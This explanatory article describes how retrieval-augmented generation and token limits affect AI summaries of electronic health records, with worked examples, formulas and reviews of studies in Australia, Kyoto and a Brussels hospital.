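# Summarising patient records with retrieval-augmented generation: how token limits lose a patient's history

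## How a patient record becomes a summary under a token limit

A patient record is everything a health system stores about one patient, including notes by doctors, nurses and other staff, test results, medication lists, reports of procedures, and documents from other hospitals. Clinicians also call it the electronic health record, or EHR. Doctors seeing a patient for the first time search it for old diagnoses, current drugs and past reactions to treatment, often with only minutes to do so. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarise the record for them.

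A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some patient records are longer than that. Many more would fit but take more money or time to process than a hospital wants to spend. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches the record for passages relevant to the summary and gives the model only those passages, so the summary will leave out any fact that the search misses.

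### How long records get

In *Call me Dr Ishmael* (2024), Patterson, Hekman and colleagues counted the notes available to physicians at 730,968 emergency visits in a Wisconsin health system between 2006 and early 2023. In 2006, when the system introduced its EHR, the median visit had 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words. In the thirteen months from January 2022, 19.12% of visits had more than 206,052 words of notes, the length of *Moby-Dick*. Emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes to read each patient's chart, examine the patient, place orders and prepare discharge instructions. The word counts understate the full record because they exclude laboratory results, radiology reports and all notes from other health organisations.

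Most people's records are much shorter. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed the notes of nearly two million adult patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The median record was 4,285 words, the mean was 16,826 and the longest was 6.6 million. Older and sicker patients tend to have longer records, so a token limit cuts more of their history. Across the Wisconsin study, patients aged 65 and over had a median of 80,120 words at each visit, compared with 7,926 for those under 35.

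Part of a patient record's length is repetition. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, use the term "note bloat" for notes that grow longer with repetitive or clinically unhelpful text. Commentators blame detailed documentation rules and careless copying, though Rule and colleagues found little evidence on causes in earlier work. Steinkamp and colleagues marked every run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and these runs made up 50.1% of all text. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so the true share of repeated text is probably higher.

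Steinkamp and colleagues regard the copying as a reasonable response to bad software. The EHR files notes by date and author, so a clinician who wants an old fact to stay visible has to paste it into the newest note. When the record is summarised, these copies take up space that could have held other facts. They also make the copied facts easier to find than a fact nobody copied, which may exist only in a single short note from years ago.

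### Tokens, windows and budgets

Language models process text in tokens, short strings of characters that average roughly three quarters of an English word. Clinical notes, with their drug names, abbreviations and numbers, use more tokens per word. The median Wisconsin chart of 2022 had 98,308 tokens, or about 1.7 per word. The count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for one of its Claude models, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with the current tokenizer and about 750,000 with the older one.

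The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model's response also counts towards this limit. In 2024 Patterson and colleagues cited a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, and more than a quarter of their 2022 charts would have exceeded it. Windows have grown since. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for every current Claude model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input. At 1.7 tokens a word, a chart the length of *Moby-Dick* is about 345,000 tokens and fits easily in these windows. Only 3.74% of the Wisconsin visits had notes longer than *War and Peace*, which is about 940,000 tokens.

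A system's token budget is the number of tokens it actually sends to the model, and this can be far smaller than the model's window. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) gave models with 128,000-token windows as little as 3,000 tokens in some of their tests. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, a perspective article on clinical AI tools, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) give reasons to send less: long prompts are costly and slow, and filling them with irrelevant text is undesirable.

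Cost is the weakest of these reasons for some models but a serious one for others. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, and OpenAI doubles the rate for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. Sending the 345,000-token chart once would cost about $6.90, compared with less than 8 cents for 7,680 tokens of selected passages. On Claude Haiku 5.5, whose input price starts at $0.10 per million tokens, sending the whole chart would cost about 3.5 cents.

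Long inputs also take longer to process and need more memory. While it writes, a model stores intermediate results for every input token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* describes how this cache consumes memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines may run out of GPU memory well before an input fills the model's stated context window.

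The last reason is accuracy. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, on artificial documents with known answers. Some questions were about people or details not in the documents. The best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions at 32,000 tokens. The rate of invented answers nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 it exceeded 10% for all 11 models that could take in that much text.

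Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when nothing in them is distracting. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between a problem and the question about it, then checked whether the model could still repeat the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, could do so for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Scores also fell when the filler was replaced with blank space. The effect was smaller for GPT-4o, a larger model. With 30,000 blank tokens, its score fell by 7 points on school mathematics problems and did not fall on simple sums. These models are now old.

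*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 come close to full marks at 512,000 tokens when the answer is a fact stated in the text. They did much worse at state tracking, where the answer depends on a long series of changes, such as where a ball ends up after the cups covering it are swapped many times. On three of the six state-tracking tasks, the models often scored no better than simple guessing strategies. Working out a current medication list is also state tracking, since the list depends on every start, stop and change of dose. The study used no patient records, and newer versions of these models have since come out, but the result is a reason to doubt that a million-token window is enough to summarise a patient's history reliably.

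### From record to prompt, step by step

Suppose a patient's record contains a telephone note from nine years ago: "lips swelled up on lisinopril, told pt to stop". Lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, is a common blood-pressure drug. Swelling of the lips can be the start of a reaction that closes the airway, so this patient should not take any ACE inhibitor again. Nobody copied the note into later entries. A hospital now uses RAG to produce a summary that should include the patient's drug reactions.

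The software first cuts every note into chunks. Myers and colleagues used overlapping chunks of 128 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk may appear whole in the next. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the model that writes the summary, then turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of often 768 to 4,096 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The embedding model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The system can do all this in advance and store the result.

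Next comes the query, for example "drug allergies and adverse reactions". The same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length, and the software compares it with every chunk by cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and c is the chunk's, each a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the list. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / 25, or 0.96.

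The software sorts the chunks by this score and keeps the top k. It then builds a prompt containing instructions for the summary followed by the k chunks, preferably with the date and type of the note each came from. The language model writes the summary from that prompt. In this basic form, the designer sets k beforehand to fit the token budget, and k stays the same whether the record contains three relevant chunks or three hundred.

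The largest retrieval setting in the experiment by Myers and colleagues gave the model 60 chunks of 128 tokens, or 7,680 tokens. Hospital stays in one of their three datasets averaged 108,000 tokens of notes, so the model received about 7% of the text. Without overlap, a stay of that length makes about 840 chunks, and retrieval leaves out about 780 of them. The true share is even smaller because neighbouring chunks overlap and repeat some of the same words.

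### Keyword search and embedding search

Embeddings are a recent alternative to matching words. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a chunk by the query words it contains:

score(q, c) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, c) · (a + 1) / ( f(t, c) + a · (1 − b + b · |c| / L) )

The sum runs over the words t of the query. f(t, c) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |c| is the chunk's length, and L is the average chunk length. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for words that appear in fewer chunks, so "lisinopril" counts for more than "patient". The constant a limits how much repeating a word adds to the score, and b sets how much the score is reduced for long chunks. A chunk that shares no words with the query scores zero.

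*CliniQ* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of search on 1,000 hospital discharge summaries, cut into 100-word chunks. The relevant chunks were sorted by how they referred to the search term. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks out of 100. A search scores 100 if the first relevant chunk is ranked first, 50 if it is second and 33 if it is third. NV-Embed-v2 was the strongest embedding model tested.

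| How the chunk refers to the term | Search term and matching text | BM25 | NV-Embed-v2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | hypertension: "hypertension" | 83.9 | 87.7 | 94.3 |
| Synonym | hypertension: "high blood pressure" | 44.8 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| Abbreviation | rheumatoid arthritis: "RA" | 38.6 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Subtype | acute renal failure: "acute tubular necrosis" | 42.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
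| Implication | hypertension: "amlodipine", a drug for it | 36.3 | 59.6 | 56.9 |

The last column merges the rankings from an expanded keyword search and two embedding models. A chunk scores 1 / (60 + its rank) in each ranking, and the software adds these scores. The combination did best across all queries, mainly because it was much better at matching exact words. Embeddings are weak at this, particularly when drug names appear in long medication lists. When Zhao and colleagues searched for drugs across all 1,000 patients at once, plain BM25 put relevant chunks at the top more reliably than any other method.

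The lisinopril note belongs in the bottom row because it contains neither "allergy" nor "reaction", so the connection is only implied. Training on medical knowledge helps somewhat. *DR.EHR* (2025) describes embedding models trained this way, which raised scores on the same test from 57 to about 80 for abbreviations and from 53 to about 64 for implied facts, which remained the hardest (scores are averages of three ranking measures). The test was easier than searching a long record, because each search covered a single discharge summary of 16.6 chunks on average, while a long record has hundreds or thousands of chunks competing for the same places.

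### Other ways to fit a record in

The simplest alternative is to fill the token budget with the most recent notes and drop everything older. This latest-notes method needs no search, and it benefits from clinicians' habit of copying older text into new notes. The full-record method gives the model the whole record, or as much of it as the context window holds.

A system can also split the work by running the model over separate notes or sections, extracting what matters from each, and merging the extracts into one summary. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, did this for patients with heart failure. They selected recent discharge summaries, primary care notes and cardiology notes, and had a model extract the items on a list drawn up by specialists. A second step turned these into a summary with references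 to the source notes. Eight physicians then answered questions about patients with and without the summary. It made no significant difference to their accuracy or overall speed. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, the lowest share for any topic. Splitting the work lets a model cover more text than fits in one prompt, but it requires more calls to the model, and in this design the model could still extract only what was in the selected notes.

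To make a running summary, the model works through the record in chronological order. It summarises one stretch, then reads the next stretch with that summary in place of the earlier text. It may drop details each time it rewrites the summary. Anthropic offers a similar method for long conversations, called compaction.

Finally, a system can search more than once. The model reads the first results, writes a new query and repeats this until it has enough information or reaches a limit. For example, if a search returns "stopped lisinopril", the model could then search for the reason. Most practical systems combine more than one of these methods.

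### Where a fact gets lost

The telephone note can drop out of the process at four points.

1. Truncation. Under the latest-notes method with a budget of 7,680 tokens, the model would receive about ten of the 145 notes in an average stay from the set above. A note from nine years earlier has no chance unless somebody copied it. The full-record method truncates too when the record is longer than the window.

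2. A chunk boundary. If the cut falls after "lips swelled up on", one chunk has a symptom without a drug and the next has a drug that somebody stopped for no stated reason. Overlap protects a short sentence like this one. It does not protect an entry in a long list whose heading, "Allergies", sits several chunks higher up. A boundary can also do harm by leaving too much in: if the call was mostly about an appointment, the embedding of the chunk will mostly represent appointments.

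3. Ranking below k. The chunk may be intact and still come 61st when the budget allows 60. Copied text makes this more likely. If the daily notes of a long stay repeat the phrase "no known drug allergies", every copy is a close match for the query, and the copies can fill all 60 places. The model then receives strong and consistent evidence for a false statement.

4. Omission by the model. The chunk reaches the prompt and the model leaves it out, perhaps because sixty other chunks contradict it or because it sits in the middle of a long input, where *General Decision Models* (2026) found that recent models use evidence least.

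Roberts and colleagues mainly distinguish the search failing to return a fact from the model failing to use it, because the two need different fixes. A better language model may help at the fourth point, but it cannot recover a passage it never received. A larger k helps at the third point, but it also lengthens the input, which makes a loss at the fourth more likely. A doctor reading the finished summary cannot see any of these losses, because an omitted fact leaves no sentence to check.

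### Measuring what a summary keeps

Researchers score both the search and the finished summary against a list of what they should contain. For example, a record might show that a patient has taken ten drugs, while the summary names eight, six of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of what the summary states that is correct: 6 / 8, or 0.75. Unsupported claims lower it.
- Recall is the share of what the summary should have stated that it does state: 6 / 10, or 0.60. Omissions lower it. For a search, recall is the share of the relevant chunks that reach the top k.
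- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot score well by naming every drug it finds or only the one it is surest of.
- The Jaccard index divides what two sets share by everything in either of them. The six correct drugs out of twelve different ones give 0.50. It also works for dates: if a patient took an antibiotic from the 1st to the 10th and the summary gives the 4th to the 12th, the two ranges share 7 days out of 12, or 0.58.
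- ROUGE counts the words or sequences of words that a summary shares with one or more summaries written by people. It needs no list of facts, which makes it cheap to run.

ROUGE is also the least trustworthy of the five measures for medical text. "Allergic to lisinopril" and "not allergic to lisinopril" differ by one word and score as near-matches, while a correct paraphrase can score badly. Myers and colleagues avoided ROUGE for similar reasons, citing earlier work in which such scores agreed poorly with human judgement of health care text. The other four measures depend on the list used to calculate them. If whoever compiled it also missed the telephone note, a summary without the lisinopril reaction can still score a recall of 1.

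## Small models run on site: aged-care summaries in Australia and what followed

Some summaries are forms with the same fields for every patient, so their contents are easy to list in advance. Alkhalaf, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried RAG on such summaries in *Applying generative AI with retrieval augmented generation*, an early study of the method. They used records from 40 residential aged-care facilities (nursing homes) in Australia, where malnutrition is a common problem. Their model, Llama 2 13B, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on an organisation's own machines. Its context window holds 4,096 tokens.

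The model wrote structured summaries of residents' nutritional status and picked out risk factors for malnutrition. The researchers checked its output by hand against reference answers. On 25 notes, the summaries were 93.25% accurate without RAG and 99.25% accurate with it. On 1,399 notes, the extracted risk factors were 90% accurate, and adding RAG did not improve accuracy. The model did well when a note stated a fact outright, but it could invent details when the note did not.

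Retrieval probably did not help in the second task because the notes were short. *Adapting Generative Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Vithanage, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on which Alkhalaf also worked, used 2,850 labelled malnutrition notes in a 972-kilobyte file, which is about 350 characters, or some 60 words, per note. A model can read a note of that length in full, so retrieval can add little.

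The gain in the first task was measured on 25 notes. A fault that affects one record in 20 has a 28% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. A single accuracy figure also combines omissions and unsupported claims. Each note is only a small part of a resident's history. A resident with one note a day for five years has about 1,800 of them, and a summary might need to mention weight loss that began in the second year and whether it was reversed. A test on 25 notes cannot show whether retrieval would find this information.

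### One search for each field

To fill in a form, a system can run a separate search for each field, using the field's name as the query. For example, it embeds "difficulty swallowing", retrieves the most similar chunks, and has the model fill in that field from them. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a similar hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses each sign or symptom the model has to look for as a query to search all the notes written since the patient's admission, which can exceed the model's context window.

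Searching separately for each field lets a model with a small window read more of the record. Suppose a form has 12 fields and the system retrieves five chunks of 128 tokens for each. No prompt then contains more than 640 tokens of the record, but the model reads up to 7,680 tokens over the whole form, as many as in the largest retrieval setting that Myers and colleagues tried. Each field also gets its own five chunks. If the system searched only once for "nutritional status", all the retrieved chunks could be about weight and none about swallowing.

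Fixed fields also suit retrieval because the answer to a field is often in a single passage, and because the designer knows every query beforehand and can improve the bad ones. For example, a search for "poor oral intake" may miss "left most of her dinner again". A designer who sees this in sample notes can add better wording to the query for that field.

Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, measured the benefit on a much larger scale. They extracted 18 variables from 20,000 clinical notes with six language models. The average F1 was 0.79 when the models read full notes, 0.86 when an embedding search chose the passages, and 0.90 with the researchers' own method, which searches for clinical entities such as diseases and drugs. Their method was also about four times as fast as reading the full notes. The models did better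 with less text when the facts to extract were named in advance. However, each search covered only one note, so retrieving only a few passages risked leaving out much less than it would in a long record.

### Questions chosen by experts

*Question-Answering Based Summarization of Electronic Health Records using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Saba, Wendelken and Shanahan, 2024) proposes a five-step method that uses full questions in place of field names. It defines a summary as the answers to a set of questions that experts consider important. A dietitian and a surgeon could have different sets of questions and so receive different summaries of the same record.

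1. The software cuts the record into paragraphs, which Saba and colleagues regard as the smallest complete units of meaning, and stores an embedding of each.
2. For each question, it retrieves the most similar paragraphs and puts them in a prompt with the question.
3. The language model returns an answer, the sentence in which it found the answer, and a confidence score.
4. The software compares the noun phrases in the question with those in the answer by cosine similarity. The final score is a weighted average of this similarity and the model's confidence.
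5. Sentences that score above a threshold go into the summary, after some tidying such as spelling out acronyms.

Saba and colleagues planned to test the method on 50 patients with hospital stays of more than ten days, with three clinicians writing reference summaries. They call their first experiments very promising but report no results. They also write, without giving evidence, that the method does not suffer from hallucination, though returning the source sentence makes an answer easier to check.

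A fact that answers none of the questions cannot enter the summary, however good the search is. Suppose a note from an old operation records that the anaesthetist struggled to insert a breathing tube. This matters a great deal before the next operation, but a list of questions for heart patients may not mention anaesthesia. If a general question such as "Is there anything else unusual?" is added, the search may still miss the note, because a note about a breathing tube is not very similar in meaning to the word "unusual".

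Experts write questions about what they expect to find, so this approach is weakest on the unexpected parts of a patient's history. It can also lose a fact that a question covers. If the question is "Has the patient had an allergic reaction to a drug?", the search may find the telephone note about lisinopril and the model may answer correctly. But the fourth step then compares "allergic reaction" with "lips", and their low similarity could put the correct answer below the threshold.

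### Reading the segments in parallel

Other systems process parts of a record separately and merge the written results, or update a summary visit by visit. Zhang, Fukuyama and colleagues (2024), at Kyoto University and its hospital, instead merged the parts while the model was choosing each word. *Optimizing Automatic Summarization of Long Clinical Records Using Dynamic Context Extension* describes their work with OpenCALM-7B, a Japanese model with 7 billion parameters and a window of only 2,048 tokens. They used Naive Bayes-based Context Extension (NBCE), which Su Jianlin devised for language models in general.

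A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ideally those probabilities would take account of every segment of the record, s₁ to sₙ, but the window has room for only one segment at a time. NBCE starts by assuming that the segments are independent of one another once the next token t is known. This is the "naive" assumption of naive Bayes, an old statistical method. Bayes' rule then gives:

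log p(t | s₁, …, sₙ) = Σ log p(t | sₖ) − (n − 1) · log p(t) + constant

Here p(t | sₖ) is the probability of the token when the model is given segment k, and p(t) is its probability when the model is given no segment. Both also depend on the instructions and on the summary written so far. The sum counts the contribution of p(t) n times, once for each segment, and the subtraction removes all but one.

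Most segments have no bearing on the next word, and their vague predictions can drown out the one that does. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a version that takes the prediction of the most certain segment and ignores the rest. Its measure of certainty is Shannon entropy:

Hₖ = − Σ p(t | sₖ) · log p(t | sₖ)

This sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and a low value means that the model gives most of the probability to a few of them. With only three possible tokens, a segment that leads to probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.57 (using base-2 logarithms). A second segment that leads to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has an entropy of 1.57, so NBCE would follow the first.

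The Kyoto system worked as follows.

1. It sampled the patient's entries at a rate of 0.15, guided by how long they were.
2. It put each sampled entry into a prompt of its own, with the instructions and the summary so far.
3. The model predicted the next token for all the prompts in parallel, and the software calculated the entropy of each prediction.
4. The software took the next token from the prediction with the lowest entropy.
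5. It added that token to every prompt and repeated the process until the summary reached a set length.

NBCE is meant to let a model with a small window cover a long record, but the system's first step discarded about 85% of the entries without regard to their content. This defeated much of the purpose of the other four steps. If every entry was equally likely to be selected, the lisinopril note had about a 15% chance of being read.

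Zhang and colleagues used the records of about 5,000 patients from 2013 to 2023. They kept the 160,000 samples whose notes and summary were most similar in wording, trained the model on them, and took 200 test cases from the same set. The test cases were therefore easier than average, and Zhang and colleagues do not report removing them from the training data. For comparison, they gave the full records to Gemini, Google's much larger model. They scored both models by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated summary and the doctor's. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the generated summary, and recall is the length of the series divided by the length of the doctor's summary.

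| Average ROUGE-L | OpenCALM-7B with NBCE, 15% sample | Gemini, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.295 | 0.228 |
| Recall | 0.082 | 0.151 |
| F1 | 0.104 | 0.147 |

Zhang and colleagues' model had an F1 29% lower than Gemini's and a recall 45% lower, although they describe this as near-parity. Its fairly high precision and very low recall are consistent with short summaries that leave out most of what the doctors wrote, but ROUGE-L scores cannot show which facts were missing. The researchers also did not run their model without NBCE, so nobody can tell how much the method contributed.

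Even with every entry included, NBCE would have trouble joining facts from different segments. Suppose one entry reads "lips swollen since starting new tablet" and another, from the same week, reads "started lisinopril". A doctor who saw both would suspect lisinopril. The model reads them in separate prompts, so it makes one prediction without the drug's name and the other without the swelling. Neither prediction gives much support to a sentence linking the drug to the swelling, and choosing the more certain one doesn't change that.

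Only the summary passes from one prompt to the next. If the model has already written there that the patient's lips swelled after a new tablet, the prompt with the second entry contains both facts and the model may connect them. Entries can also contradict each other, as when an old one says "takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" and a later one says "lisinopril stopped". The model can make confident predictions from either. Entropy doesn't measure how recent an entry is, so the old entry may override the later one.

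*Some Supplementary Explanations and Analyses of the NBCE Method* describes a further weakness. When no segment leads to a confident prediction, the choice can switch between segments at every token, which makes the text incoherent and hallucination worse. Ji, Li and Song (2026), in *Soft-NBCE*, also found that abrupt switching disrupts reasoning across segments. They replace the single choice with a mixture of the predictions, with weights based on their entropy. This should make the transitions smoother, but each prediction is still based on only one segment.

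### Later work in aged care

In a 2025 follow-up, Vithanage and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, and notes from 40 facilities in New South Wales. The model had to find 83 kinds of agitated behaviour in people with dementia, such as shouting or pacing, and 37 risk factors for malnutrition. RAG searched a small file of example notes, 83 for agitation and 37 for malnutrition, rather than the residents' histories, to show the model how nurses describe these things.

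Retrieval raised F1 by 21% and recall by 16% when the prompt also contained a few worked examples, but made no significant difference without them. The study tested for omissions only within single notes, by measuring recall, which falls when the model misses behaviours or risk factors. All the notes fitted within the 8,192-token limit that the researchers worked with. They name summarisation as a task still to be explored.

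In *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, Vithanage, Duong and colleagues (2026) kept the same model and varied the retrieval. They added a third task, finding signs of frailty, and again searched a reference file rather than a resident's history. Raising k from 1 to 5 improved accuracy by 23% for frailty, 11% for malnutrition and 10% for agitation. Raising it to 20 brought no further significant gain.

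Setting k to 5 for patient records on this evidence would be a mistake. The reference file was compact and each entry covered a distinct concept, so five entries could supply most of what the model needed. In a real patient record, the first five chunks retrieved may be copies of the same sentence. Vithanage and colleagues expect larger values of k to help when the searched text is more repetitive.

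Their most surprising result came from building the same system with two common RAG toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 47% lower with LlamaIndex, the toolkit used in the 2025 study. They suspect that LlamaIndex's default settings split notes in worse places, among other differences, but they did not test these explanations separately. If they are right, a setting that few hospitals would think to check can matter more than the choice of embedding model, which made no significant difference in the same study.

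### An assistant inside a Belgian hospital's record system

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), moves from test sets to daily use. Their hospital, the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, installed an assistant in its record system. Clinicians open it from a patient's record to ask questions or request a summary. It runs Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, on the hospital's own server.

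The assistant uses RAG without ranking the patient's notes by similarity to the question. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations from the structured part of the record, each with its date. The software then goes through the signed documents in chronological order, skips those with little information, and adds up to 20 of the rest, stopping at 50,000 characters. That is about 12,500 tokens at four characters per token, and probably more in French. It includes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports from other hospitals. Griot and colleagues assumed that discharge letters contain all the history a clinician needs.

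The structured list is a useful safeguard. If somebody had entered the lisinopril reaction there as an allergy, it would be in every prompt, however old it was. If the reaction is recorded only in the telephone note, it will be in the prompt only when that note is selected for one of the 20 places.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations, of which 26.5% were for summaries and 36.8% were searches for specific information. The figures show that clinicians will use such a tool when it is built into the record. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or effects on patients.

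Nobody compared the summaries with the full records to check for omissions, so the only evidence comes from users who chose to rate a response. In the pilot, users rated 47 of 815 responses. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating, given in 6 of the 16 cases where the user chose a reason, while hallucination was chosen once. Several comments concern long histories. One physician pointed out that the patient's tumour marker had been measured every three months "for a very long time". Another wrote that the system had no access to the patient's cancer history. A third complained that it muddled the timeline and confused a current blood clot with past treatment to prevent clots.

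These reports cannot show how often the system omits facts. A physician can report a missing fact only if they already know it or find it elsewhere, and busy users rarely report anything. After the hospital-wide launch, the share of responses that users rated fell below 1%. Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations or using a second model to look for errors.

### Privacy, memory and small budgets

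The Kyoto, Australian and Belgian groups all ran their own models on locally controlled machines and gave privacy as a reason. Most models with the largest context windows run in their developers' data centres, so using one means sending patient records to another company. Privacy law often allows this under contract, but many hospitals prefer to avoid the extra legal work and risk. The Brussels hospital also wanted more freedom to adapt and validate the system than outside vendors offered.

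A hospital that keeps the work on site has to fit the model and its key-value cache into the memory it can afford. The size of the cache depends on the model's design and the length of the input:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 131,072 bytes. An input of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.1 gigabytes, and one that fills the model's advertised window of 128,000 tokens needs about 16.8. The model takes up another 8 gigabytes when compressed to one byte per parameter, as it was in the 2025 aged-care study. Each prompt-based test in that study ran on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model and one record that filled the window would use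 nearly all of that, so a second user would have to wait.

A larger budget lets a hospital process more of a patient's record at once, but limits remain. The Brussels server has eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and cost $400,000, which Griot and colleagues say is out of reach for most hospitals. It can handle up to 50 requests at once, but each request needs its own cache, so long prompts reduce the number of people it can serve. Qwen3-235B, as first released, also reads only 32,768 tokens unless the operator extends its window. The patient's documents must share that space with the structured data, any medical literature the model looks up, the conversation and the answer. For hospitals that only need to run a model, Griot and colleagues suggest a smaller one on hardware costing less than $50,000.

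The larger context windows of leading companies' models do little to help a hospital that runs a small model on site. The study Vithanage and colleagues published in September 2026 still used Llama 3.1-8B, a model from 2024. They chose it partly because of the GPUs available to them, the option of running it on local servers, and Australian privacy rules.

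## Retrieved passages, latest notes and full records compared on three hospital tasks

A hospital may prefer to send a model only 8,000 tokens of a patient's record, even if the model can read 128,000. Whether accuracy suffers depends on which tokens it sends and what the summary has to contain. Myers and colleagues tested this in 2025 on notes from real hospital stays. They had three language models produce three kinds of list from either retrieved chunks, the latest notes, or as much of the stay as would fit in a 128,000-token window.

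### How the comparison worked

The stays came from one US hospital system, with 200 for each task. Every stay lasted at least seven days and had at least 15,000 tokens of notes. The researchers wrote one search query per task by hand.

| Task | Mean notes per stay | Mean tokens per stay | Longest stay, in tokens | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the scans | 110 | 74,000 | 401,000 | "X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, NM imaging, echocardiogram, fluoroscopy" |
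| Date the antibiotics | 145 | 108,000 | 1.4 million | "What antibiotics is the patient taking?" |
| Name the key diagnoses | 111 | 75,000 | 389,000 | "What are the patient's diagnoses?" |

The software embedded the 128-token chunks with BGE-en-large-v1.5, a general-purpose embedding model, and retrieved the 20, 40 or 60 chunks most similar to the query. Including instructions, these prompts were about 3,000, 5,500 and 8,000 tokens long, so the latest-notes method used the same three lengths. Two larger settings allowed up to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens of latest notes. At 128,000 tokens, the model received every note from a stay of average length, which amounts to the full-record method, but the oldest notes from the longest stays still didn't fit.

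Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, came from OpenAI, and the third, DeepSeek-R1, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To keep the models from copying the answers, the researchers withheld the discharge summary in the scan and diagnosis tasks. In the antibiotics task, they withheld all notes by infectious disease specialists and everything written after the specialist's consultation.

### Listing the scans

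The models had to list every scan the patient had during the stay, with its type, date and body part. The correct answers came from the hospital's table of procedures. The F1 scores below, out of 100, ignore the body part. They also accept a date that is off by one day, because the date on a note is sometimes the day it was filed.

| Text given to the model | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
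|---|---|---|---|
| Latest notes, 3,000 tokens | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 chunks | 54.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Latest notes, 8,000 tokens | 18.5 | 22.2 | 23.3 |
| 60 chunks | 64.0 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Latest notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 58.0 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 66.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |

With 8,000 tokens to spend, retrieval scored more than three times as high as the latest notes. It also beat 64,000 tokens of latest notes with every model and came within 1.7 to 3.6 points of the largest setting. (The article's text gives o4-mini's shortfall as 5.56 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.56.)

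The latest-notes method's errors were mostly omissions. With 8,000 tokens of the latest notes, 63% of the scans GPT-4o-mini listed were correct, but it found only 11% of the scans the patient had undergone. With 60 retrieved chunks, 72% of the scans it listed were correct, and it found 57% of the patient's scans.

Even at the largest setting, recall was only between 60% and 71%, although most stays probably fitted in the window. Myers and colleagues did not analyse the errors on this task. The models may have overlooked scans in the long input, or the procedure table may list scans that no note mentions.

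### Dating the antibiotics

When a patient has a severe infection, an infectious disease specialist reads the notes and lists which antibiotics the patient has had for it and when. The models had to reproduce that list, leaving out antibiotics given as a precaution or for something else.

The score is the Jaccard index of the date ranges, averaged over the drugs. A missing or wrong drug counts as 0. For comparison, the researchers took all anti-infective drugs and their dates from the hospital's log of administered doses. That list scored 0.465, partly because the log does not separate treatment of the main infection from other uses.

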